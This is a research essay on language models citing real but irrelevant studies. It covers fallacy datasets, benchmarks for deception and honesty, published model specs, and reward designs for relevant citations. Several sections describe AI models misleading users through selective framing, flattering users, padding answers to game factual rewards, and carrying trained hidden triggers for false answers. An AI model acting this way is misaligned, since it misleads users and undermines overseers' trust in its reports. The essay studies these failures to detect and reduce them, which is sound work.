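The "missing context" rating also might not apply to the cold-shower answer. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* describes content that "implies a false claim without directly stating it", such as authentic excerpts from a speech combined in a way that changes their meaning. A fact-checker would first have to show that the implied claim is false, and nobody has shown that cold showers don't improve creativity.

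Researchers don't agree on whether misused studies count as misinformation. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. Nearly all researchers' definitions include false information, and many but not all include information that is misleading without being entirely false. A tool that performs well against "misinformation" may therefore never have been tested on claims that are true but misleading.

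Even with a suitable category, the work is slow. A fact-checker can confirm the quotation about N95 respirators by searching the paper for it. To see how the websites misused it, they have to read enough of the paper to learn what the trials compared, know why that matters, and work out what conclusion readers are supposed to draw. If a website never states that conclusion, its author can deny having meant it.

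### Finding the hidden premise

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, developed a way to write down the unstated part of such an argument. They began with 527 articles by Health Feedback, a site where Science Feedback reviews medical claims, and found 208 scientific publications that the claims had misrepresented. They reconstructed 184 of the arguments, most of them about covid-19. Each reconstruction has four parts:

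1. The *accurate premise* is something the study really found.
2. The *publication context* is a detail of the study that weakens the claim.
3. The *fallacious premise* is the unjustified assumption that someone would need to make to get from the study to the claim despite that detail.
4. The *claim* is the false conclusion.

In symbols, with *p*<sub>0</sub> for the accurate premise, *p̄* for each fallacious premise and *c* for the claim:

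$$\{p_0\} \not\Rightarrow c \qquad \text{but} \qquad \{p_0, \bar{p}_1, \dots, \bar{p}_N\} \Rightarrow c$$

The arrow means "strongly supports" rather than "proves", because scientific studies rarely prove a claim. The accurate premise doesn't support the claim on its own, but it would if the fallacious premises were true.

One claim in the dataset is that hydroxychloroquine cures covid-19. It relies on a 2005 study that found a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with a coronavirus by up to 94% at high concentrations. A reader has to make three assumptions to get from this finding to the claim.

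| Detail of the study | Assumption needed | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| It tested cells in a laboratory | What works in cells works in a whole person | Composition |
| It used SARS-CoV-1, the virus that causes SARS | The virus that causes covid-19 responds in the same way | False equivalence |
| It tested chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine has the same effect | False equivalence |

A GRADE panel would find similar mismatches between the study and the claim. Some of the assumptions are weaker than others. It is reasonable to suspect that the two drugs have similar effects because they are close chemical relatives, but assuming that lab results will carry over to patients is riskier, since many drugs that stop a virus in a dish fail in patients. Missci labels each fallacy by type but doesn't rate how much it weakens the argument.

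The dataset uses nine classes of fallacy.

| Class | The mistaken assumption |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | An unclear term means the same thing in the study and in the claim |
| Impossible expectations | Something that doesn't work perfectly is no use |
| False equivalence | Two things that share one feature behave alike |
| False dilemma | There are only two possibilities |
| Biased sample | An unrepresentative group shows what is true of everyone |
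| Hasty generalisation | A few cases are enough to establish a general rule |
| Causal oversimplification | Things that occur together must be cause and effect, or an outcome has only one cause |
| Composition or division | What is true of a part is true of the whole, or the reverse |
| Exclusion | Evidence against the claim can be left out |

Exclusion was the most common label, partly because the annotators used it when none of the others fit. Exclusion and false equivalence together made up 45.3% of the labels.

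The model fits most of the cold-shower answer. For example, the step from attention in rats to creativity in people is a false equivalence. But Missci deals with one publication at a time, so it can't represent an argument that combines three studies. It would also miss the contrary research on noradrenaline and creativity that the answer leaves out, because that research is in other papers.

These errors are also hard for people to spot. The three master's students who annotated the dataset worked from the fact-checkers' explanations of what was wrong, but they agreed only moderately on the type of fallacy (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52). On average, each found 72.5% of the fallacies in the final version of an argument. A reader without the fact-checkers' article would probably find fewer.

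### How models handled misused studies

Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama 2 a claim, the accurate premise and a detail that undermined the claim. They asked the models to write the missing premise and name the fallacy. GPT-4's first choice of fallacy was correct in 31.7% of cases and Llama 2's in 22.3%, compared with 13.1% for random guessing. GPT-4 identified at least one fallacy correctly in 57.1% of the arguments.

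The models did much better when they were given the missing premise. GPT-4 then named the fallacy correctly up to 77.1% of the time and Llama 2 up to 64.5%. The two tests used different scoring rules, but the higher scores suggest that much of the difficulty is in working out the premise.

Naming the fallacy may also be too strict a test, because several names can fit the same mistake. Human readers judged that 67% or 87% of the premises in a sample of GPT-4's answers, depending on the instructions, would bridge the gap between study and claim, compared with 23% or 17% for Llama 2. So GPT-4 could often explain the error even when it chose the wrong name. However, it had already been given the crucial detail, such as the use of cell cultures, and it never had to decide whether anything was wrong, because every claim in the test was false.

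*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced MissciPlus, a more realistic follow-up dataset that replaces the simplified statements with passages from the original studies. The team found a matching passage for 76.8% of the statements. When they couldn't find one, the most common reason was that the statement described something the study had *not* done, such as including a group who wore no masks. A checker that only searches a paper for relevant sentences will miss this problem. For instance, there was no reason for the paper on the mood study in the cold-shower answer to mention that creativity wasn't measured.

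The researchers then tested fact-checking systems, small models that judge whether a passage supports a claim, on the misused passages. These models scored between 82% and 91% on the datasets developers normally use to test them. When given 84 false claims and passages from the studies those claims misrepresented, they accepted between 37% and 56% of the claims as supported. Their verdicts changed little when the passage with the accurate finding also contained the detail that undermined the claim.

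Larger language models had a related problem. Glockner and colleagues asked four of them whether claims were true, first without evidence and then with passages from the studies. The table shows the share of claims each model called true.

| Model | False claims, no evidence | False claims, with misused passages | True claims, no evidence | True claims, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% | 49.7% | 55.0% |
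| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 8.3% | 44.4% | 68.7% | 80.3% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.0% | 23.8% | 29.7% | 58.7% |

The passages made all four models more willing to accept both true and false claims. For GPT-4, acceptance of false claims rose by about 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by only about 5. The models' training data probably included articles debunking many of the false claims, which would explain why the models rejected nearly all of those claims at first. They might do worse on a new claim that nobody has debunked.

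Telling the models to look for fallacies did not solve the problem. In preliminary tests, they found fallacies in 85% to 99% of the false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of the true ones.

### Tests of newer models

These models date from 2024 or earlier. Two studies from 2026 tested newer ones for related weaknesses.

For *The Facade of Truth* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues wrote 4,800 false claims and had an AI system invent evidence for them and revise it until it was hard to disprove. Models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, which left out important context or slightly changed a true story, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without the invented evidence to 3.91 with it. For obvious falsehoods, the rating rose from 1.19 to 2.86.

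The evidence was invented, as in the experiments with false news stories, so this tested misplaced trust rather than the ability to judge relevance. Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model first work out what the evidence was meant to make the reader believe, and why. This might not work as well on chatbot answers, because a model can cite a tangential study without any intention to deceive.

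Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested whether a citation that contains no evidence affects a model's accuracy. They attached real or invented citations to 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. A citation typically gave only an author, a journal or other source, and a year, without describing the work's findings. An AI judge then decided whether each model response contained an error.

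| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Change with an invented citation (percentage points) | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | +22.3 | Fewer errors |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | +19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | +15.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | +10.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | +3.8 | More errors |
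| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | +3.7 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | +3.2 | No clear change |

Adding a citation, real or invented, made all seven models less accurate when accuracy was averaged over true and false claims. Real citations increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points.

Three of the models don't seem to have deferred to the citation, although Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, as we would expect if a citation made them more likely to reject any claim. The judge recorded only whether a response contained an error, so its labels can't confirm this. A name and a date are not a reason to change a verdict, so either reaction is a problem for a developer who wants to use such a model as a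 checker.

The quality of a citation also had little influence on the models. Invented citations had about the same effect whether they named a prestigious journal or an obscure one. The effect of a citation from the wrong field varied greatly between models. For Claude Haiku, it made almost no difference whether the citation and the claim came from the same field, but DeepSeek made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and on 35.7% of those with a citation from another field.

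One part of the experiment accidentally resembles tangential citation. The general knowledge claims came from a dataset with no academic references, so the researchers attached real but unrelated references from the other three fields. But the prompts didn't describe any findings from those works, so the models had no evidence to assess for relevance. None of the seven models tested was among the most capable of 2026, although the larger ones were not consistently more resistant than the smaller ones.

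### Why checking that a source exists is not enough

Many new tools for checking citations look only for invented references. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CiteVerifier. It extracts the title from each reference, searches academic databases and then the web, and compares the title with the closest match. If the two are more than 90% similar, it counts the citation as valid.

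The tool works well for its purpose. Only 0.4% of references from real papers fell at or below the threshold, compared with 50.3% of references that language models had written. The tool flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million citations in 56,381 computer science papers. Sixteen people then checked these by hand over about a month and confirmed that 739 were invalid. The invalid citations appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total, and the share rose to 1.61% for papers from 2025.

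That is about one invalid reference in every 3,000. Reviews of other fields have found much higher rates of citations that misrepresent a real source. The fields and methods differ, but nonexistent references seem to be a small share of the citation errors in published research.

CiteVerifier would approve all three studies in the cold-shower answer and the journal articles cited on the anti-mask websites, because it never compares a paper's content with the claim it is cited for. A chatbot that displayed the result as a "verified" badge might make things worse if users took the badge to mean that the sources supported the answer.

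A tool that checks whether a cited paper supports an answer would need to do several things that CiteVerifier doesn't. It would have to identify the answer's main conclusion, even if no citation is attached to it, and read the full paper to see which population, treatment, comparison and outcome it studied. It would then have to state the assumption that connects the finding to the conclusion and look for independent evidence about that assumption.

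For the mood study, the assumption might be that if cold water improves people's mood, it also makes them more creative. Once the tool has written this down, someone can research it like any other claim. The Missci results give some reason to think this would help, since models were much better at classifying a bad assumption when it was given to them.

Even good evidence often depends on unproven assumptions. When a GRADE team applied the results of warfarin trials to dialysis patients, for example, it had to assume that the results carried over. A tool that rejected every argument with an unproven assumption would reject most useful indirect evidence. The models in the MissciPlus study similarly found fallacies in nearly every true claim. The tool would need to estimate how much the assumption weakens the argument, for example by estimating how likely the finding would be if the claim were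 false.

Testing such a tool would require a dataset other than Missci, because every claim in Missci is false. A model could do well by relying on memorized information that the claims are false, without identifying how they misuse their sources. A better test would pair the same true claim with a relevant study in one case and an irrelevant study in another. The model would have to accept the first argument and reject the second, and it could not tell them apart by whether the claim is true.

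## What honesty rules and honesty tests count

A company would have a clear reason to build such a tool if its own rules required models to cite relevant evidence. Anthropic publishes its rules for models in Claude's constitution, and OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Both companies forbid more than outright lying, but they seem to address the relevance of evidence only under more general principles.

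### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. The rule covers intentionally creating a false impression with technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasise out of kindness, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery, be open about how confident it is, and examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones.

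Because of the word "intentionally", the cold-shower answer breaks the rule against deception if the model chose the three studies to make the user believe something they don't show, but not if it failed to notice that none of them measured creativity. Even then, the answer would fall short on calibration, because "It probably is" is too confident, and on scrutiny, because the model accepted a convenient conclusion too easily.

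OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, while care includes doing work that people can rely on. A tangential citation could violate honesty if the model knows the study is beside the point, or care if the model can't tell, because its work is then unreliable.

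Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the previous one, so the earlier rules are probably still a fair guide. The February 2025 version, discussed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had separate rules on lying, sycophancy, expressing uncertainty, and factual or reasoning errors. The rule on lying also covered deliberately withholding context that would materially change the user's understanding, and another rule named selective emphasis as an improper way to steer users. Both rules would apply to a model that deliberately left out the contrary research on noradrenaline, but citing an irrelevant study by mistake would be a reasoning error.

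In the new version, OpenAI also warns against flattery. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its capabilities where people most need them. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information. Someone who hopes cold showers are making them more creative might well want to know that nobody seems to have tested this.

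Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as setting rules of action and Anthropic's as emphasizing character. A model with a good general sense of honesty might avoid irrelevant evidence without a specific rule against it, but a specific rule would be easier to test.

Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI now has for how well its models follow the Model Spec. Tests like these will catch a model's use of irrelevant evidence only if they include cases that involve it.

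### How MASK detects a lie

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests whether models stay truthful when they have an incentive to lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the parts of each test item:

1. The *proposition* is a statement that can be true or false.
2. The *ground truth* records which it is.
3. The *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to lie about the proposition.
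4. The *belief-elicitation prompt* asks about it without that pressure, to establish what the model knows.

Researchers can then make two comparisons. With *S* for what the model states under pressure, *B* for its belief and *T* for the truth:

$$\text{honest: } S = B \qquad\qquad \text{accurate: } B = T$$

A model lies when it contradicts its own belief, so a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but honest. If a test doesn't separate honesty from accuracy, a model could appear to become more honest just by learning more facts.

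Suppose a pressure prompt tells the model that it works for a company selling cold-water tubs, and the proposition is "Immersion in cold water raises noradrenaline." The model's statement is true and matches its belief, so the model passes. It would also pass on the rat experiment and the mood study.

The proposition "Cold showers make people more creative" would be a poor test item for catching this problem. Nobody knows whether it is true, so the item would have no ground truth. The model could also describe its three studies without ever stating the proposition, leaving no *S* to compare with its belief.

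A proposition about the evidence would work better, such as "Studies have found that cold showers make people more creative", because reviewers can check it against the literature. If a model knows of no such study but writes "What you are noticing fits the science", it has at least implied something it doesn't believe. The grader would then have to decide whether an implication counts as a statement, and so whether the model lied or misled.

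### Fifty benchmarks and three ways to mislead

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 benchmarks, including MASK, that test some form of deception. It classifies each by what the model misrepresents, such as facts about the world or the sources of its information, and by the mechanism the model uses.

| Mechanism | What the model does | Example with a citation | Benchmarks that test it, out of 50 | Citation benchmarks that test it, out of 3 |
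|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Produces false content | Cites a paper that doesn't exist | 50 | 3 |
| Omission | Leaves out relevant true information | Doesn't disclose that it wrote a passage without consulting a source | 9 | 0 |
| Pragmatic distortion | Misleads with technically true statements | Quotes a real paper accurately for a claim the paper doesn't support | 3 | 0 |

The last example is almost exactly a tangential citation. According to the review's classification, none of the three citation benchmarks tests for it, and no benchmark of any kind focuses mainly on pragmatic distortion. Three touch on it, but their main subjects are misdirection in a social deduction game, unethical persuasion, and a kind of flattery in which models affirm whichever side of a moral conflict the user takes.

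The totals in Shi and colleagues' review contain a small error. They give 48 benchmarks that test fabrication and 11 that test omission, but the review's detailed tables list 49 and 10. Moving one benchmark, AbstentionBench, from omission to fabrication in the totals would make the numbers match.

The classification may also understate what citation tests can detect. One of the three, CiteAudit, compares claims with passages from the cited papers, so it could catch some citations of real papers that don't support the claim. Audits such as Jeong's check for this problem, but the review doesn't include them. Researchers have tested whether citations support claims, but mostly to measure accuracy rather than honesty.

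Shi and colleagues explain that tests concentrate on fabrication because testing for omission requires someone to specify what the model should have mentioned, and testing for pragmatic distortion requires someone to judge what a reader would infer. They recommend that designers of factual benchmarks add versions that test whether the model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly.

They also say that such outputs "evade simple fact-checking". Natarajan and colleagues report that the benchmark Liars' Bench includes "evasion through irrelevant truths", but Shi and colleagues classify it as testing only fabrication. Even if it does test evasion, that is a slightly different fault, because a model that evades a question uses a true statement to avoid answering, whereas a tangential citation is part of the answer.

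### When an unsupported inference counts as deception

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied how confident models are when they deceive. With each answer, a model reported how likely the answer was to be true (*belief*) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (*commitment*). The tests included 334 items from MASK.

Asad and colleagues used an AI judge to find deceptive answers, giving it each question, a reference answer, the model's written reasoning and its final answer. They told the judge to flag an answer only if it could identify who would be misled, the materially false belief they would form, and evidence that the model was misleading them deliberately.

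The instructions also list ten innocent explanations, including that the model "makes an unsupported inference without evidence of deliberate misleading behaviour." But under the same instructions, true statements "can be deceptive when deliberately selected or framed" to create a false impression.

Under these rules, the judge could reach opposite verdicts on the same cold-shower answer, depending on the model's reasoning. If the reasoning included "There's no research on creativity, but the user wants a yes, so I'll make it look as if there is," the judge should flag the answer. If the reasoning instead went from noradrenaline to attention and from attention to creativity, with no sign that the model noticed a gap, the judge should treat the answer as an honest mistake.

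This rule makes sense because a person who misapplies a study isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, and the remedy for a mistake may not work on a model that misleads deliberately. The study's main result also depends on separating mistakes from deception. When Qwen3-32B answered the MASK items without any instruction to lie, its average belief was 0.26 for answers the judge flagged and 0.71 for the others. A model that makes an honest mistake usually believes its answer, so counting mistakes as deception would have blurred this difference.

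A study using these rules can't measure how often models cite irrelevant evidence, because the judge gives the label "none" to sound answers, honest mistakes, and cases where it can't tell whether the model meant to mislead. Asad and colleagues warn in the instructions that this label doesn't certify an answer as correct. A model could therefore get a low deception rate while regularly supporting its claims with irrelevant studies.

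Judging intent is difficult even with detailed rules. Asad and colleagues gave three other AI judges 600 responses and the same instructions as the original judge, GPT-5-Nano. The other judges' agreement with it ranged from a kappa of 0.39 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-Nano agreed more closely with human annotators. It caught 88.9% of the answers they considered deceptive, and they agreed with 94.4% of its flags, excluding answers they found unclear.

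### Honesty, reasoning or calibration

Shi and colleagues define a model as deceptive when its outputs systematically give people false beliefs or keep such beliefs in place, regardless of intent. A model that often cites irrelevant studies, leaving readers thinking that science supports its claims, is deceptive under this definition whatever caused the habit. The false belief is about the evidence, so the definition can apply even if the claims are true.

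This approach has an advantage for users, who can't see why a model chose a study and may be equally misled whatever the reason. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that falsely states that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could make this same statement because it lacks accurate information, because it has learned to agree with users, or because it is pursuing a goal such as keeping the user engaged.

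The disadvantage is that "deceptive" then covers both a scheming model and a confused one. If a developer reported that its new model was 30% less deceptive under such a definition, we wouldn't know whether the model had become more honest or just better at science. Shi and colleagues partly address this by separating *behavioural* deception, a side effect of training, from *strategic* deception, in which a model selects misleading outputs to advance a goal. They regard most current sycophancy as plausibly behavioural.

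A tangential citation may instead be a failure of reasoning, in which the model fails to distinguish improving mood from improving creativity. If so, better models should make the mistake less often, and tests like Missci would be the right way to measure progress. But a model that can spot a weak inference won't necessarily check its own answers for one, especially if its training rewarded agreement.

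A third view treats the problem as one of calibration. The cold-shower answer would be much better if it began "Nobody knows" instead of "It probably is". A practical advantage of this view is that nobody has to establish what the model intended. However, researchers normally measure calibration by checking whether, for example, claims made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. They can't do this for questions that nobody has answered, which are the ones where a model has only indirect evidence to cite.

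AbstentionBench avoids this difficulty by rewarding models for declining to answer such questions. According to Shi and colleagues, it found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining, on average. So better reasoning may not fix the problem by itself, and some kinds of training might make it worse.

Correcting the stated confidence may not be enough either. A model could write "It's possible, though nobody knows" and then describe the same three studies at length. The first sentence would be well calibrated, but readers might still take the studies as evidence. Shi and colleagues classify hedging that understates or buries uncertainty as a form of pragmatic distortion.

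The three views are compatible, since different models could produce the same citation for different reasons. The calibration view describes what is wrong with the cold-shower answer's conclusion, and the other two are possible explanations of how the model reached it. It makes sense to measure how often models cite irrelevant evidence before investigating why.

### Who should test for it

Independent auditors could make the first measurement without access to a model's reasoning. They could collect answers and have people who know the subject judge whether each finding gives good reason to believe the conclusion. The citation audits already include most of these steps, but auditors would need to examine the answer's main conclusion as well as the sentences with links.

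To investigate the cause, researchers could ask the same model about the study in a new conversation. For the cold-shower answer, they might ask, "Does a study of mood after one cold bath show that cold showers improve creativity?" If the model says yes, it probably made a reasoning error. If it says no, it was able to recognise the problem but didn't use that ability in its original answer. Asad and colleagues similarly had models reassess their answers outside the original conversation, and found that the models' belief in their deceptive answers remained low.

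Researchers could also change what the user hopes to hear. One user might write that they love their cold showers, and another that they hate them and want an excuse to stop. If the model cites irrelevant studies about equally often to both users, this looks like a general weakness. If it mostly cites them to support what the user wants to hear, it looks like sycophancy. Shi and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison to evaluators, but the comparison alone wouldn't show that the model meant to mislead.

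Evidence of deliberate misleading is harder for outsiders to get. Asad and colleagues could read the models' reasoning because they mostly used open models, but auditors of commercial chatbots may see only the final answer. Developers are best placed to collect it. Shi and colleagues recommend that developers also monitor citation accuracy and flattery in deployed models and check whether training rewards the wrong behaviour. Since a developer has an interest in a favourable result, outsiders should be able to repeat at least the first measurement.

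An important weakness of the follow-up question is that training can change what a model reports believing. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely in response to a hidden trigger, and some of these models reported high belief in their false answers. Similarly, a model that has learned to treat loosely related studies as support might sincerely say that the mood study is relevant. To researchers, this would look like a simple reasoning error, even though training for approval had caused it.

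## Training models to cite evidence that bears on the claim

If training can teach a model to treat loosely related studies as support, different training might teach it to stop. That training would have to reward relevant evidence more than irrelevant evidence. Rewarding true statements, the obvious remedy for false ones, doesn't do this and can make the problem worse.

### How a reward for truth can backfire

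*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's separate statements that are true. Suppose a checker splits the cold-shower answer into its three findings and its conclusion, treating the last sentence as a repeat of the first. The three findings are true, but the conclusion gets no credit because nobody has established it, so precision is 3/4. If the model added two more true statements, that cold water narrows blood vessels in the skin and that noradrenaline raises blood pressure, precision would rise to 5/6, but the user would have no better reason to believe that cold showers make people creative.

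A different reward could score each finding from 0 to 1 by how far it supports the conclusion. Suppose a rater gives the mood study 0.2 and the other two findings 0. A statement that answers the question directly gets 1 if the evidence supports it and 0 if not. The reward is still the total divided by the number of statements.

| Version of the answer | Reward for truth | Reward for support |
|---|---|---|
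| Original | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.2/4 = 0.05 |
| Two more irrelevant findings | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.2/6 = 0.03 |
| Three findings, with the conclusion left for the reader to infer | 3/3 = 1 | 0.2/3 = 0.07 |
| "Nobody seems to have tested this" | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |

Padding the answer now lowers its score. The last two versions also get the same reward for truth, so a model could earn full marks by deleting "It probably is" and letting the user draw that conclusion from the findings. Under the reward for support, the honest answer scores much higher. The 0.2 is invented, but the four versions would rank in the same order with any value above zero. To use this reward, however, a rater has to work out what the answer implies.

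### Rewarding relevance as well as truth

Padding of this kind has appeared in real training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's answer to the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" The answer identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. It scored well on both precision and detail.

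To prevent this, they added a term for relevance to the reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

*T* is the number of factual statements in the answer, and *F* is the number that an automatic checker could confirm by searching the web. *W* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

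The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 7,000 AI-written questions, using 3,000 to teach it the format and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The table shows average results on six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| What the training rewarded | Precision | Confirmed statements per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
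| Nothing (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the most accurate answers and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the model had raised its scores with general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding relevance to the reward for precision raised the win rate by 11 percentage points and lowered precision by less than two points.

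This is good evidence that a reward for truth can encourage irrelevant facts and that adding another term to the reward can discourage them. But the judge compares whole answers for general quality and relevance to the question, without checking whether each finding supports the conclusion. The cold-shower answer stays on the subject, so a judge might well prefer it to a blunter one.

The formula can also reward padding directly. In Chen and colleagues' main model, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1. Before any bonus for relevance, the original cold-shower answer would score 0.6 (3/5) and the padded one about 0.71 (5/7). "Nobody seems to have tested this" would score 0.5 (1/2) if the checker accepted it, and at most 0.6 with the full bonus. An honest answer with three true statements would score 0.75 before the bonus, so this is mainly a problem for short answers. The study had no human evaluation, and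 its models weren't asked to cite sources.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for facts with a general quality score and a penalty for long or redundant answers. Penalizing length is a crude way to discourage padding, because a decisive trial and an irrelevant rat study of the same length receive the same penalty.

### Correct answers and misplaced citations

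Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model that learns to answer correctly also learns to cite the right evidence. They used three search agents, which are models trained to look things up before answering. All three started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their training had rewarded correct final answers.

Each model answered questions from five supplied passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the original Qwen model first correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

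On the three datasets based on Wikipedia, the original model moved its citation to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about 13%. The three trained agents did so for between 12% and 15%. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searching, so the result covers only how the agents cite passages.

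Because the altered passages shared only four words with the claim, this result supports the idea that models choose citations partly by matching words. It also suggests that developers will have to reward good citations directly. *GRACE* (2026) reports a similar conflict in models' reasoning. When training rewarded only the final answer, a small model's answers improved, but its reasoning steps became less faithful to the text it was given, and one judge's faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. In two larger models, adding a reward for faithful steps improved both answers and faithfulness.

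### Rewarding citations that support their claims

Few researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to cite evidence that bears on the claim. In 45% of the studies that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, researchers trained a model, usually by having it imitate good examples.

GopherCite, a system from the AI company DeepMind, was an early and influential attempt. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had a 280-billion-parameter model answer questions from web pages and back each answer with a quotation. The software forced the quotations to be exact. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better of two answers. The team trained a reward model on 33,242 of these rated pairs.

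When the model was trained only to imitate good examples, 36% of its answers to questions that asked for explanations were both plausible and supported. Reinforcement learning raised this to 46%, and having the reward model pick the best of 16 answers raised it to 67%. On simpler factual questions, the best version reached 80%.

GopherCite's raters were told that a quotation had to be enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and that evidence which "is not pertinent to the question or the answer" can't support it. A rater who followed this rule should reject the cold-shower answer. GopherCite's training could therefore discourage tangential citations in principle, but only when raters noticed that the evidence was irrelevant, and the published results don't show how often they did.

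Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out cherry-picked quotations, and that a single quotation can't support claims that need several pieces of evidence or an argument linking the evidence to the claim. Requiring a quotation can also work against honest answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. If no page says that the drink can't make wings grow, there is nothing to quote in support of a truthful answer. "Nobody has tested this" is also hard to support with a quotation, since few papers list what hasn't been studied.

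Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced the human raters with a small model that judges whether a passage supports a sentence. They used three rewards:

- *Correctness* depends on how many of the expected pieces of information the answer contains.
- *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their cited passages support.
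- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support their sentence.

In one study, researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on about 3,000 examples from three datasets. On the dataset of mostly "how" and "why" questions, citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% and citation precision from 45.7% to 60.2%. The gains were smaller on the second dataset and close to zero on the third, where the answers were lists of names.

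Afterwards, the researchers inspected 30 answers for citation errors. In 31.6% of the errors, the model had cited a passage that was irrelevant to the answer, for example because none of the available passages was relevant and it had answered from its own training. The reported percentages are consistent with only 19 errors in total, so this figure is rough, but the model still cited irrelevant passages after being trained with a reward designed to prevent this.

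Like the citation audits, this reward checks one sentence at a time, so it would pass the three findings in the cold-shower answer and penalise the uncited "It probably is". The model could avoid the penalty by deleting that sentence and leaving the conclusion to the reader. The method therefore catches unsupported sentences and irrelevant links attached directly to a claim, but not well-cited findings that fail to support the answer's conclusion.

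### Removing the source to see what changes

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a way to reward citations without raters or a separate judge. If a model relied on the text it cites, it should be less likely to write the same sentence when that text is missing, and still likely to write it when the cited text is all it has. With *r* for the sentence, *E* for the cited text and *C* for everything the model was given, the reward is:

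$$R = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the model can produce the sentence from the cited text alone. The second is low if the model can't easily produce the sentence without that text.

The team used this score to choose the best of up to ten possible citations for each sentence, then trained a model to prefer those choices. The training used only about 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. On a benchmark of long documents, the model's citation score (F1, which combines recall and precision) rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the model also chose among several citations while answering. Because the better citations tended to be slightly longer, the team added random nearby citations to some of the rejected examples so that the model wouldn't simply learn to cite more.

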